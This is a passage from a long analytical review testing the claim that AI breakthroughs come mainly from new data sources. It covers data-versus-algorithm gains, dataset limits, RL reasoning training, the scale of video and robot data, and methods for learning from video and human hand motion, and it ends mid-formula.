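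The experiment also leaves open whether the two designs have different limits, which matters for Morris's argument. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same floor from both before fitting their curves, so the results show only how fast each design approaches the limit of the data. A four-year delay is compatible with Morris's guess that some other network would eventually have absorbed the web, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of network makes little difference.

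### Dividing progress between algorithms and data

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of language-modelling performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They counted any improvement that computing power could not explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better data, which is why Beren objects to the label. Their statistical method may also have inflated the estimate, perhaps by a factor of ten.

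Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct Ho's estimate from individual improvements. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order from a small transformer, and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. At the scale of 2023, they estimate a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold, the product of 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for a better balance between model size and amount of data, and 2.6 for everything else. Ho's estimate is 6.5 times higher. Better data may explain some of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

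Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, compares the gains from newer data with those from newer model recipes. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took a published model recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

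This appears to be the best quantitative support for Morris, but the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest architectural gain. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes lay in keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which small runs cannot measure. Most of the corpora are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. The factor of 12 came largely from choosing better pages from this existing source, for example with a classifier that predicts which ones will improve a model, rather than from a new source of data.

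One corpus in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, the Pile, did add new kinds of material. It draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. It did much worse than OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and little of what a small model learns from patents seems to help with them. At the scale tested, variety alone did not produce general ability, but Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText at larger scales because it is much bigger.

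### Whether a dataset has a ceiling

Morris's fourth premise, that a model can learn only so much from a given dataset, now matters in practice. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report that computation for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows about 3%. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, set no limit on computation, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach on text the model had not seen.

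The usual approach soon hit a limit. Repeating the text too many times, or making the model too large, eventually raised the loss, because the model was memorising its training text. Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its customary strength. Now larger models did better, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within about 0.04 of the limit, and no model trained this way should get below 3.43.

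The limit of 3.43 depended on the training method as well as the data. When Kim and colleagues trained many models of 300 million parameters on the same text, from different random starting points, and averaged their predictions, the limit fell to 3.34. Letting each model overfit a little more lowered it to 3.27. Increasing both the size and the number of models gave a limit that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match. They also compressed an eight-model ensemble into one small model that kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

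At 3% a year, the web would take more than fifty years to grow by a factor of 5.17. However, the gain can be made only once, and the main experiments used about 1/74,000 as much text as DeepSeek-V3. Kim and colleagues' scaling laws predict that the gain will persist with more data, but nobody has shown this at the size of a frontier model.

Rewriting the text gives a further gain. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the same group (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) had another language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article. With 32 versions of each document, the loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as if there had been 1.48 times as much real data, and then levelled off. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64. Splitting each document into pieces and adding generated reasoning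 to connect them raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off. The rewriting model had been trained on far more text, so its rewrites may have added knowledge that wasn't in the original documents. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain, but they didn't settle the question by training a rewriter from scratch on the same 200 million tokens.

The joined documents also worked better when the original came after its rephrasings than when it came first. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because reconstructing a detailed text from a looser version is harder than the reverse. Finzi and colleagues had argued that learning the harder direction of such a pair can leave more reusable structure in a model, although a learner with unlimited computing power would get the same information from either order.

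Reusing data can also do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) finds that repetition can waste computation, based on experiments in which repeated material made up a tenth of the training tokens and the largest model had 344 million parameters. Some researchers first train models on artificial sequences that are not language, hoping the models learn habits useful for language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that this approach had earlier reduced perplexity by up to 8.6%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so an 8.6% reduction means the loss fell by about 0.09. The paper finds that such training can help when natural text is scarce.

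There must be some limit to what a model can learn from a dataset, since no training method can extract a fact that none of the documents contains or implies. But so far, the limits researchers have run into have come from their methods at least as much as from their data. If a fivefold gain carried over to the whole web, a set of fairly simple techniques would provide much of the improvement that Morris expects from a new data source.

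### Whether reasoning training adds ability or draws it out

The fourth breakthrough would be a weak case for the thesis if verifiers only bring out what a model had already learned from the web. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time,

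pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Say a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but given 256 attempts it has a better than 99% chance of solving each one. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

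Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. In one of their own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Unlike reinforcement learning, learning to copy R1's worked solutions widened the range of problems a small model could solve, because the model stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts.

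A base model might also reach a right answer by luck, through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps at every number of attempts. Luck does not easily explain Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. They also read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest grade-school problems, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. They checked only a handful of cases on contest problems, so luck is harder to rule out there.

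Morris has since produced striking evidence that the knowledge is already in the model before reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with about 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers across the network. The model's score on the GSM8K math test rose from 76% to 91%, but only to 83% when the same 13 numbers were trained to imitate worked solutions. Since 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, they suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

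The result is weaker on harder problems. For a version of the model specialised for mathematics, adjusting 196 numbers raised the average score over six tests from 37.2 to 43.7, while adjusting every parameter raised it to 59.5. On AIME contest problems, the scores were 20 and 40 respectively. The pretraining data of the models that responded best may also have included similar problems, and Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many adjusted numbers to reach the same performance.

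Other experiments, which control what the model knows beforehand, show that reinforcement learning can teach it something new. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The training set left out every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of it. The base model could write expressions of that form, but very rarely for the puzzles that called for them, even with 512 times as many attempts. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used the missing form correctly, first with three numbers and then with four.

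*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new kinds of problems only if the model already has the component skills. One model had learned the component skills of a task separately, and another had learned the combined task by imitation. Both then had the same reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the first model solved problems that its earlier version could not solve in 512 attempts. The second model's earlier version caught up with it within 32 attempts, so training had only made existing solutions more likely.

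*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range because the model learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, and that putting problems in a suitable order can extend that range. So the disagreement is partly about which training methods people test. It is also about what counts as a new ability, because a solution that a base model would find once in a billion attempts is within its range in theory but not in practice.

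All these models are small by current standards. A few hundred samples from the base versions of today's leading models would be very unlikely to contain the mathematical proofs that the finished models have found. Verifiers may not explain all of that difference, since those models also had better pretraining and far more computation to think with. Most plausibly, verifiers supply few facts but can teach a model to select and combine skills it already has, sometimes taking it well beyond what it could do before. If so, the leap to reasoning models depended heavily on web text that developers had been using for years.

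### Four cases chosen in hindsight

The breakthroughs each needed data, a method and computing power at once, so any of the three can be credited with every breakthrough. Someone who thought hardware drove progress could make a list as good as Morris's: AlexNet made full use of graphics cards, GPT-3 used far more computation than any earlier language model, InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, and o1 introduced a new way to use computation.

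Morris's choice of cases is also open to dispute. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, divides the same years differently. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and 2026 the start of another age of research. His main turning point is 2020, the year of GPT-3, a model Morris leaves out. He also expects the next advances to come from the kind of work that Morris advises researchers to do less of.

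The four cases show that a rich data source can go unused for a long time. ImageNet was available three years before AlexNet, web text more than a decade before GPT-3, and compilers about seventy years before reasoning models. YouTube has been accumulating videos since 2005. In the Freethink essay, Morris expects Google to train on them as soon as models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough, which again makes the method and the hardware the missing ingredients.

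## Video: how much there is, how models learn from it and what it has added

Morris favours video partly because there seems to be much more of it than text. Published estimates support this, but the gap they show is smaller than the essay suggests and depends heavily on how the data is counted.

### How much text and video there is

The figures that researchers still cite come from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, updated 2024). They estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this comes to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is poor, and they think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without hurting model performance, but training on good text several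 times has some value. After both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets of early 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion. The forecast is therefore that public text will run out around 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. It would run out sooner if developers overtrained, which means training a smaller model on more text than is optimal so that it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock by 2027 and hundredfold by 2025.

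Private text, which Morris came to favour later in 2025, would help only a little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of this text would gravely violate users' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

The paper's estimate for video is 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents, or 2.6 times the indexed web. It assumes ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours of video per minute, counts each second as one picture worth 30 tokens, and scales up the result using YouTube's 7% share of web traffic. The figure of 30 is a compromise between an estimate that a picture holds at least as much information as three text tokens and the hundreds of tokens that image models use. But these inputs multiply to about 4,000 trillion, and the published total would fit 10 tokens per second instead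 of 30.

On either figure, video would not postpone a shortage for long. Training sets are growing 2.4-fold a year, so adding 1,350 trillion tokens to the web's 510 trillion would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and adding 4,000 trillion would delay it by two and a half years. This assumes that developers could use as large a share of the video as of the text. Villalobos and colleagues also conclude that video would not prevent a bottleneck. The techniques of Kim and colleagues, which matched standard training on 5.17 times as much text, would delay the shortage by nearly two years if they worked at full scale.

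The numbers get much bigger if we count tokens the way video models do. At 500 hours a minute, YouTube uploads come to about 263 million hours a year. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, took one frame every five seconds and turned it into about 576 tokens. At that rate, a year of uploads comes to about 110 trillion tokens, more than seven times DeepSeek-V3's whole pretraining set. One frame per second would give five times as many tokens. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and New York University, used one frame per second but only 256 tokens per frame.

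| How the video becomes tokens | Tokens per second of video | Tokens in a year of YouTube uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, if someone speaks throughout | 3 | 3 trillion |
| Villalobos and colleagues, value that fits their published total | 10 | 9 trillion |
| Villalobos and colleagues, value they state | 30 | 28 trillion |
| Hwang and colleagues, one frame every five seconds | 115 | 109 trillion |
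| Tong and colleagues, one frame per second | 256 | 242 trillion |
| Frames as in Hwang and colleagues, but one per second | 576 | 545 trillion |

Every row describes the same videos, yet the last count is about 180 times the first, so token counts do not measure information. A frame gets 576 tokens whether it shows a surgeon at work or a parked car, and if the car hasn't moved, the next frame's 576 tokens add almost nothing. Unpredictable detail is not necessarily useful either. Footage of heavy rain has a lot of randomness and not much structure, in the terms Finzi and colleagues use. The transcript row is low because it leaves out everything visible, though for a recorded lecture it may contain most of what is worth learning.

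### Four ways to learn from a video

Suppose a short clip shows someone pouring water into a glass until it spills over the rim.

The simplest approach is to turn the clip into text. Speech recognition software can transcribe what the person says, or a captioning model can describe the scene, and a language model then trains on the text by ordinary next-token prediction. But people rarely describe what everyone can see, so the transcript may contain nothing about the water. A caption might read "a person overfills a glass" and leave out how the water bulges above the rim before it spills. Hwang and colleagues point out that captions also contain the captioning model's mistakes, and that captioning the web's videos frame by frame would be expensive.

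Video generators learn to produce the frames themselves, usually by diffusion. If a model simply guessed the next frame, it would do badly whenever several things could happen. When the water might spill to the left or to the right, the guess with the smallest average error is a blur of both. Diffusion avoids this by training the model to remove noise. In the version that Tong and colleagues use, called flow matching, an encoder converts the frame into a list of numbers, z₀, and training mixes them with random noise, ε:

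z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean frame. The model sees the noisy frame along with any earlier frames and text, and learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the frame. Say one of the numbers is 0.8 in the clean frame, its noise is −0.4, and t is 0.5. The model receives 0.2 and should predict 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining half of the way gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, the correct value. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and takes 25 steps, predicting the direction again at each one. The noise it happens to start from helps determine which way the water spills.

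Predicting the next visual token is closer to how language models already learn. In the method of Hwang and colleagues, an encoder represents each small patch of a frame as a vector of 2,048 numbers. These vectors, row by row and frame by frame, form one long sequence that the language model reads as if it were text. Patches have no fixed vocabulary, so the model cannot give each possible patch a probability, as it does with words. Instead it predicts a vector u, and the loss compares this with the actual next vector v:

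loss = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The loss is 0 when the predicted and actual vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. At each step, training treats the actual vector as a fixed target, because otherwise the encoder could lower the loss by giving all patches similar vectors. Most predictions are about the rest of a frame the model has already partly seen, such as how the edge of the glass continues. The model has to anticipate movement mainly in the first rows of each new frame.

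V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, also predicts features instead of pixels, but it does so for hidden regions of a video. The features are vectors produced by an encoder. The encoder learns during training too, so it can drop unpredictable details, such as the position of each droplet, and keep the fact that the glass has overflowed. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 without text on over a million hours of internet video, about 0.4% of what YouTube receives in a year. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan simple movements for a robot arm.

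### What leading developers have disclosed

Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, from December 2023, lists video among the pretraining data. In June 2025, CNBC reported that Google was using YouTube videos to train both Gemini and Veo 3, its video generator, and YouTube confirmed that it used some of its videos to train AI models. Google has not published the share of video in Gemini's training data or the results of training Gemini without it, so outsiders cannot tell what the video contributed.

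OpenAI has said less, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the company had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to help train GPT-4. Even if someone was speaking the whole time, a million hours would yield only about 11 billion tokens, a small part of a training set of trillions. Transcripts may be valuable for their conversational style or subjects, but they leave out almost all of the visual material.

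Video is therefore not entirely new in the sense Morris's thesis requires, and may not be new at all for Google. If it still produces a leap, the cause will be either much more video or a better way of learning from it.

### Training on text and video from the start

The most informative experiments train the same model with and without video. Tong and colleagues did this from scratch, whereas most multimodal models start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to tell what the visual data contributed. Their standard model has 2.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion for any one token, because text and images pass through partly separate layers. They trained one version on 520 billion tokens of web text alone, and the others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual material: raw video, captioned pictures, or a mixture that also included recordings labelled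 with actions.

Tong and colleagues tested how well each model predicted new text. On held-out pages from DCLM, the web collection that supplied the training text, the model trained on text and video did slightly better than the text-only model. On Notes, a private collection that differs more from the training text, every multimodal model did slightly worse than the text-only one, and the text-and-video model came closest. Image captions harmed text prediction most in both tests. The researchers attribute this to the captions' writing style rather than to the pictures, partly because captions less like web text in style did more harm.

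In a separate series of runs to measure scaling, the multimodal model trained with 10^21 operations had a perplexity of 13.3 on DCLM, against 13.6 for the text-only model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower. On Notes, the perplexities were 23.7 and 23.8. The DCLM result reversed with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The multimodal version had a perplexity of 12.3 and the text-only version 12.0. Overall, visual data seems to have had almost no effect on text prediction.

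The main comparison also gives video an advantage, because all the models had the same amount of text but the multimodal ones trained on twice as many tokens in total, which took roughly twice the computation. The comparison shows that developers can add video without much damage to text prediction, but not that video is a better use of the extra computation than another 520 billion tokens of text. For text prediction itself, the small gain on DCLM makes that unlikely.

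Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of captioned pictures. More text steadily improved the pictures a model generated, but more pictures hardly changed how well it predicted text. One reason is probably that the picture tests start from a written description, so doing well on them also requires language ability.

Video did improve other visual abilities. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of video answered image questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Models trained with captioned pictures or plain text in place of the video also did better than the questions-only model.

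Tong and colleagues found something similar when they trained a world model, which predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. The model took four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicted the next view. Replacing half of 100 billion tokens of robot navigation data with ordinary video made the model better at planning routes, and video helped more than pictures or text. In another test with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1% of the mixture. General video can evidently replace a great deal of specialised data for a closely related visual task.

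### Whether vision needs more data than language

The scaling runs also show how best to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. If C is the budget, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of tokens, then

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

Tong and colleagues found a = 0.47 and b = 0.53 for language, and a = 0.37 and b = 0.63 for vision. So with 100 times the computation, the best amount of text grows about 11-fold and the best amount of visual data about 18-fold. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much visual data per token of text as a model with 1 billion, and one with a trillion would need 51 times as much.

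If these exponents held at that scale, the large supply of video would be important, because a frontier model would need enormous quantities of it to learn vision efficiently. But the gap between language and vision was smaller in mixture-of-experts models, with data exponents of 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The vision loss was also measured on still images with captions, so the exponents may not apply to predicting movement. And they describe how to lower the loss on images with the least compute, but not how much doing so would improve anything else.

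Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, found no clear gap between language and multimodal data. They trained models on text and images, without video, and measured a data exponent of about 0.35 for language and between 0.31 and 0.38 for multimodal data, depending on the mixture. Their models read image patches directly, whereas those of Tong and colleagues used an encoder already trained on captioned pictures, and the two studies' results differ even for language. It is therefore too early to treat vision's greater need for data as a general law.

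In the same study, matching a text-only model's loss on text took an estimated 5%, 10% and 17% more total computation when multimodal tokens equalled 10%, 20% and 30% of the text tokens. By Wu and colleagues' fit, the computation spent on text fell by about 5% with the 10% mixture, so the images replaced some of the text but took more computation than they saved. Some of that saving may have come from the captions and articles that accompanied the images.

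### Adding video to a finished language model

Mid-training an existing language model on raw video is a cheaper way to find out whether video helps than retraining a frontier model from scratch. Hwang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They cut 6.99 million clips from public YouTube videos, each with 16 frames taken five seconds apart, for a total of 64.4 billion visual tokens. The model was trained to predict the next visual token, without captions or other text. It then went through instruction tuning on 3.9 million images with questions and answers. A control model had the same instruction tuning but skipped the video.

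| Test | Original language model | Instruction tuning only | Video, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four video tests, average | – | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Ten image tests, average | – | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Fourteen text tests, average | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 45.6 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| BBH, multi-step reasoning | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

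Video training raised the score on every video and image test, but the gains were not distributed as you would expect if the model was learning how the world moves. The average gain was larger on still images (5.1 points) than on videos (2.9). The biggest gain, 8.2 points, was on questions about charts, and the next biggest was on scanned documents. The score on TempCompass, which tests fine distinctions in time, such as the direction or speed of a movement, rose by only 1.5 points. The language model had never received visual input before, so the 64 billion tokens of training may mostly have taught it to use the encoder's output.

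Still images might have worked as well as video. Hwang and colleagues did not train a model on an equal number of unrelated pictures or on the same frames in random order, and they say that shuffling the frames would show whether the order of events matters. When they trained the model to predict a caption of the next frame instead of its visual tokens, it scored nearly as well on video (52.5) and images (53.5). When it predicted a caption of the current frame, it did no better on images than the control. Training on raw video thus worked as well as training on captions and did not require writing any, although the encoder had already learned from captioned images.

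The video model scored higher on text, but the data are consistent with video having no effect on text ability. GSM8K and BBH account for about 10 of the 12 points it gained across the fourteen tests, and the other twelve tests differ by an average of only 0.14 points. The GSM8K and BBH scores are also unstable. Scores on the mathematics and reasoning tests fluctuated by up to 9 points during training, and on BBH two instruction-tuning runs from the same starting model differed by 11.7 points, twice the gain from video.

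The model trained on video was still much worse at mathematics than the original language model, solving 55% of the GSM8K problems compared with 73% before any visual training. The loss probably came from the later instruction tuning, which used only questions about images. Video cannot be the cause, because the control fell even further, to 50%. Other developers have seen the same loss and reduced it by mixing in ordinary text. At most, video may have limited the loss from instruction tuning here.

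The image and video gains also levelled off early. After 30% of the video, the average image score had risen by 4.9 points and the video score by 3.1, and neither changed by as much as half a point over the remaining 70%. That first 30% is about 47,000 hours, which people upload to YouTube in roughly an hour and a half. The supply of video was therefore far from being the limit for this model and method.

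Hwang and colleagues leave open the possibility that a larger model, or one that saw frames more often, would keep improving for longer. Their model saw only one frame every five seconds, and a glass can fall and break between two frames. Still, the early levelling off is a bad sign for anyone hoping to repeat the history of web text, where the loss kept falling as models grew.

### Video generators as general vision models

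Video generators offer a more encouraging parallel with language models. GPT-3 could translate or summarise when asked, without separate training for each task. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google's Veo 3 for the same ability. They gave the model a first frame and a written instruction, such as to turn every edge in the picture black, and examined the resulting eight-second video. Across 62 kinds of task and more than 18,000 videos, the model managed many things it had not been specifically trained to do, including outlining objects, removing noise, showing which things float, and taking objects out of a pile in an order that would not make the rest collapse.

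Given ten attempts, Veo 3 scored 0.77 on a measure of edge detection, against 0.90 for the best specialised model, though it lost some of those points for drawing real edges that the human annotators had left out. Also given ten attempts at each, it found a route through 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier. When Veo 3 was asked to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best-worded instruction beat the worst by 40 to 64 percentage points. It separated objects more easily against a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens are so common in its training data.

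Some of this ability may not come from video. A language model rewrites each instruction before it reaches Veo 3, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that this model probably solved some of the puzzles, such as sudoku. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading language model at the time, could not reliably solve the mazes and a few other key tasks from the image alone. But Gemini did better than Veo 3 on the small mazes when they were written out as text characters. Evidently a system can solve a maze without having learned from video if the maze is in a suitable format.

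By 2026, a video generator could match specialised models after a modest amount of extra training. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCeption, a system built from WAN 2.1, an open model that turns text into video. GenCeption takes a video and a written request, such as for a map of distances, and returns another video in which colours or shades of grey represent the measurements. It does this in one pass instead of WAN 2.1's usual 50 steps. Unlike Veo 3 in the earlier tests, WAN 2.1 had to be fine-tuned for these tasks, mostly on 7,500 computer-made videos of people.

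When trained for depth alone, the system misjudged distances by 7.1% on average across three sets of test footage. Three leading specialised models had errors of 6.7%, 8.2% and 9.6%, after training on about 70 to 500 times as many frames. The system also worked on animals and robots, although almost all of the fine-tuning videos showed people. A network with the same design but random starting parameters learned almost nothing from the fine-tuning, so the ability must have come mainly from learning to generate video.

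It is less clear that generating frames is the best way to learn from video. After fine-tuning on the same data, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters had an error of 12.2% in estimating depth, while models that had learned by filling in hidden parts of videos had errors of 15.4% or more. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for generation. But the generator was also larger and had learned from different videos, which came with written descriptions, and any of these differences could explain its lower error.

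Video generators therefore look like a plausible route to a general vision model, one that does for vision what language models did for text. Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model more directly in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*. They froze a video generator with 5 billion parameters and a language model with 4 billion, then trained small add-on modules of the same type for each. The video model received each puzzle as an image, and the language model received it as text.

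On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. The video model also did better at sudoku, and it learned to find routes through grids from as few as a tenth of the examples the language model needed. Both models were small even for 2025, and o1-preview solved more of the ARC-AGI puzzles in one attempt (21%) than the video model did in two. The language model did better at chess, where the task was to find a checkmating move. Acuaviva and colleagues think this is because the web contains so much writing about chess.

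## Robot and first-person data: how it is gathered and how its effects scale

Robots, Morris's other candidate, start from a worse position than video. A language model learns to predict the next token, which web text contains at every position. A video of someone opening a jar contains the next frame, but not the motor commands a robot would need to open it. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that language models had some 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that robotics has no equivalent stock. Unlike writing, recording a robot's joint angles had little use before people wanted to train robots.

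### Where the data comes from

Much of the robot data so far comes from teleoperation, in which a person moves a set of controls and the robot copies the movement. Software records the camera images and the position of every joint. During training, the model receives the images and joint positions from one moment and predicts the next movement. The loss measures how far the prediction is from what the operator did.

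These recordings suit the robot exactly because they come from it. But someone has to operate the robot for every minute of data, and even a low-cost station costs about $20,000 (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *HumanScale*). DROID, a public collection, holds 350 hours of recordings that 50 people took twelve months to gather. Operators can't feel what the robot is touching, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same, according to The Robot Report. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

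Some developers collect data without a robot. A person holds or wears a sensor-fitted gripper like the robot's and does the task by hand. In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 10,000 hours this way. The robotics company Generalist had collected half a million hours by the time it released the model described in its *GEN-1*. According to Trendflows' *The 99% Line*, Generalist's data comes from people wearing pincer-like devices on their hands.

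Simulation is cheap to run and records every movement perfectly. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and shifting points of contact, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A test called GAUGE compared three leading physics simulators with measurements of real motion in 14 families of task. According to the newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, none was accurate in all 14, and the largest errors were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects.

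Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, is most hopeful about data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells package-sorting machines. They have sorted over 100 million packages, and in four years they recorded 22 years' worth of data. This data costs little extra to collect and comes from real work, but it covers only the few tasks that robots can already do well enough for companies to sell them.

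The remaining source is egocentric video, which people film with a head-mounted camera while they cook, repair things or work in a factory. It requires only an ordinary camera or headset, not a robot. Egocentric-100K holds about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 workers, several times as much as all public teleoperation data combined. The drawback is that the video shows human hands, and software has to estimate how they moved.

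### The current size of the gap

Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" is between the text and images that train a large vision-language model, which he estimates would take about 100,000 years to read and view, and the largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of, which held about one year of recordings. His estimate is about right for text alone. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take some 84,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

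At 8,760 hours a year, Goldberg's target is 876 million hours. How far away that is now depends on what counts as robot data.

| Source | Main weakness | Large collection, in hours | Shortfall against 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Needs a robot and an operator throughout | About 20,000, all public data | 44,000-fold |
| Deployed robots | Few kinds of task | About 190,000, Ambi | 4,500-fold |
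| Handheld or worn grippers | Simple grippers instead of fingers | 500,000, Generalist | 1,800-fold |
| Egocentric video with estimated movements | Human hands, imprecise labels | 1,000,000, Dyna Robotics | 900-fold |
| Simulation | Inaccurate contact and friction | No fixed limit | – |

So the gap has shrunk about a hundredfold if data from human hands is included, but only by about half for public recordings of robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist sells robot models and Goldberg's company sells robots that rely partly on conventional engineering, so each has a commercial reason for its view of the gap.

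The comparison is also weak because hours don't measure how much information the data contains. A sorting robot learns very little from its millionth package. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs of reading. Developers also build recent robot models on models that have already learned from web text, pictures or video, so the robot data isn't all they learn from.

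Goldberg also considered online video. He estimated that YouTube holds 35,000 years of footage, which looks far too low, since people upload about 500 hours a minute, or 30,000 years of footage a year. He rejected video mainly because he did not expect anyone to find a way to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional footage in the foreseeable future. Researchers still haven't, but the 2026 experiments suggest that robots can learn a lot from inexact movements.

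### Turning a human hand into a robot hand

Suppose someone wearing a head camera unscrews the cap of a bottle. Zheng and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA and two universities, first use existing software to estimate how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were in every frame. From these they work out the movement of the wrist:

ΔW_t = W₀⁻¹ W_t

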